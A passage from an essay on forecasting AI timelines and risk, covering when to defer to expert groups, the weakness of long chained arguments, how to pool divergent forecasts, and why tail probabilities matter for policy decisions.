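A person who disagrees with a well-informed group should consider that the group may know something she doesn't. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs. He proved that if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their probabilities must be identical. Real people start from different beliefs and can't be sure that others are rational or honest, so the theorem doesn't require anyone to adopt the average. But it does make ignoring equally well-informed people hard to justify.

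Long arguments are also easy to overrate. If an argument needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that when an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. The commenter added that safety researchers have more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if the danger is real.

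The case for trusting arguments is strongest where track records are thin, and even superforecasters have thin track records on questions about AI several decades ahead. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue in several steps, because precedent never supports such a prediction. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead when several routes lead to the same result. The concerned group's first argument was that avoiding extinction also requires many things to go right.

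Another advantage of arguments is that people can inspect and repair them. When METR publishes a new doubling time, anyone can put it into the AI Futures Project's model, but nobody can tell from LEAP's median how its experts would respond. Groups also depend on members who think for themselves, because a panel whose members all repeated last year's median would add no new information.

A reasonable compromise is to start from a group's forecast and change it only for a reason its members didn't have or clearly misjudged. METR's October report is a reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, because the panel answered in the spring. A general feeling that experts are too timid is not enough without evidence of how far their errors extend to the question at hand.

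### Decisions that depend on extreme outcomes

The median date for AGI matters for some decisions, such as when to replace a university course, but hardly matters for others. Suppose two advisers both give 2045 as their median, but one gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030 and the other gives it 15%. A government could spend $1 billion now on preparations that would prevent $30 billion of damage if AGI arrived before 2030, and would otherwise be useless. The expected benefit is $0.6 billion on the first adviser's estimate and $4.5 billion on the second's, so only the second estimate justifies the spending.

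People can also be optimistic overall and still see a serious chance of disaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of researchers in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2026 both experts and superforecasters thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. That is compatible with their much lower estimates for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

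The choice of pooling rule matters most for these small probabilities. Combining the adversarial collaboration's final medians of 0.12% and 20% gives about 10% with the mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, both rules give results on the same side of 50%. But a precaution that is worthwhile only above 5% would be justified here only if the mean were used. If a government thinks one of the two groups is right and has no idea which, it should use the mean, because its expected loss is the average of the losses the two groups predict.

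Estimates of extreme outcomes are also the least reliable, so a decision that would change if the probability moved from 10% to 2% is poorly supported. One sceptic in the collaboration argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. That makes sense for cheap precautions, such as outside audits of AI companies, which would be worth paying for at either probability. The argument is much weaker for a long halt to AI development, which would also delay new medicines and other benefits, and might be justified at 25% but not at 1%.
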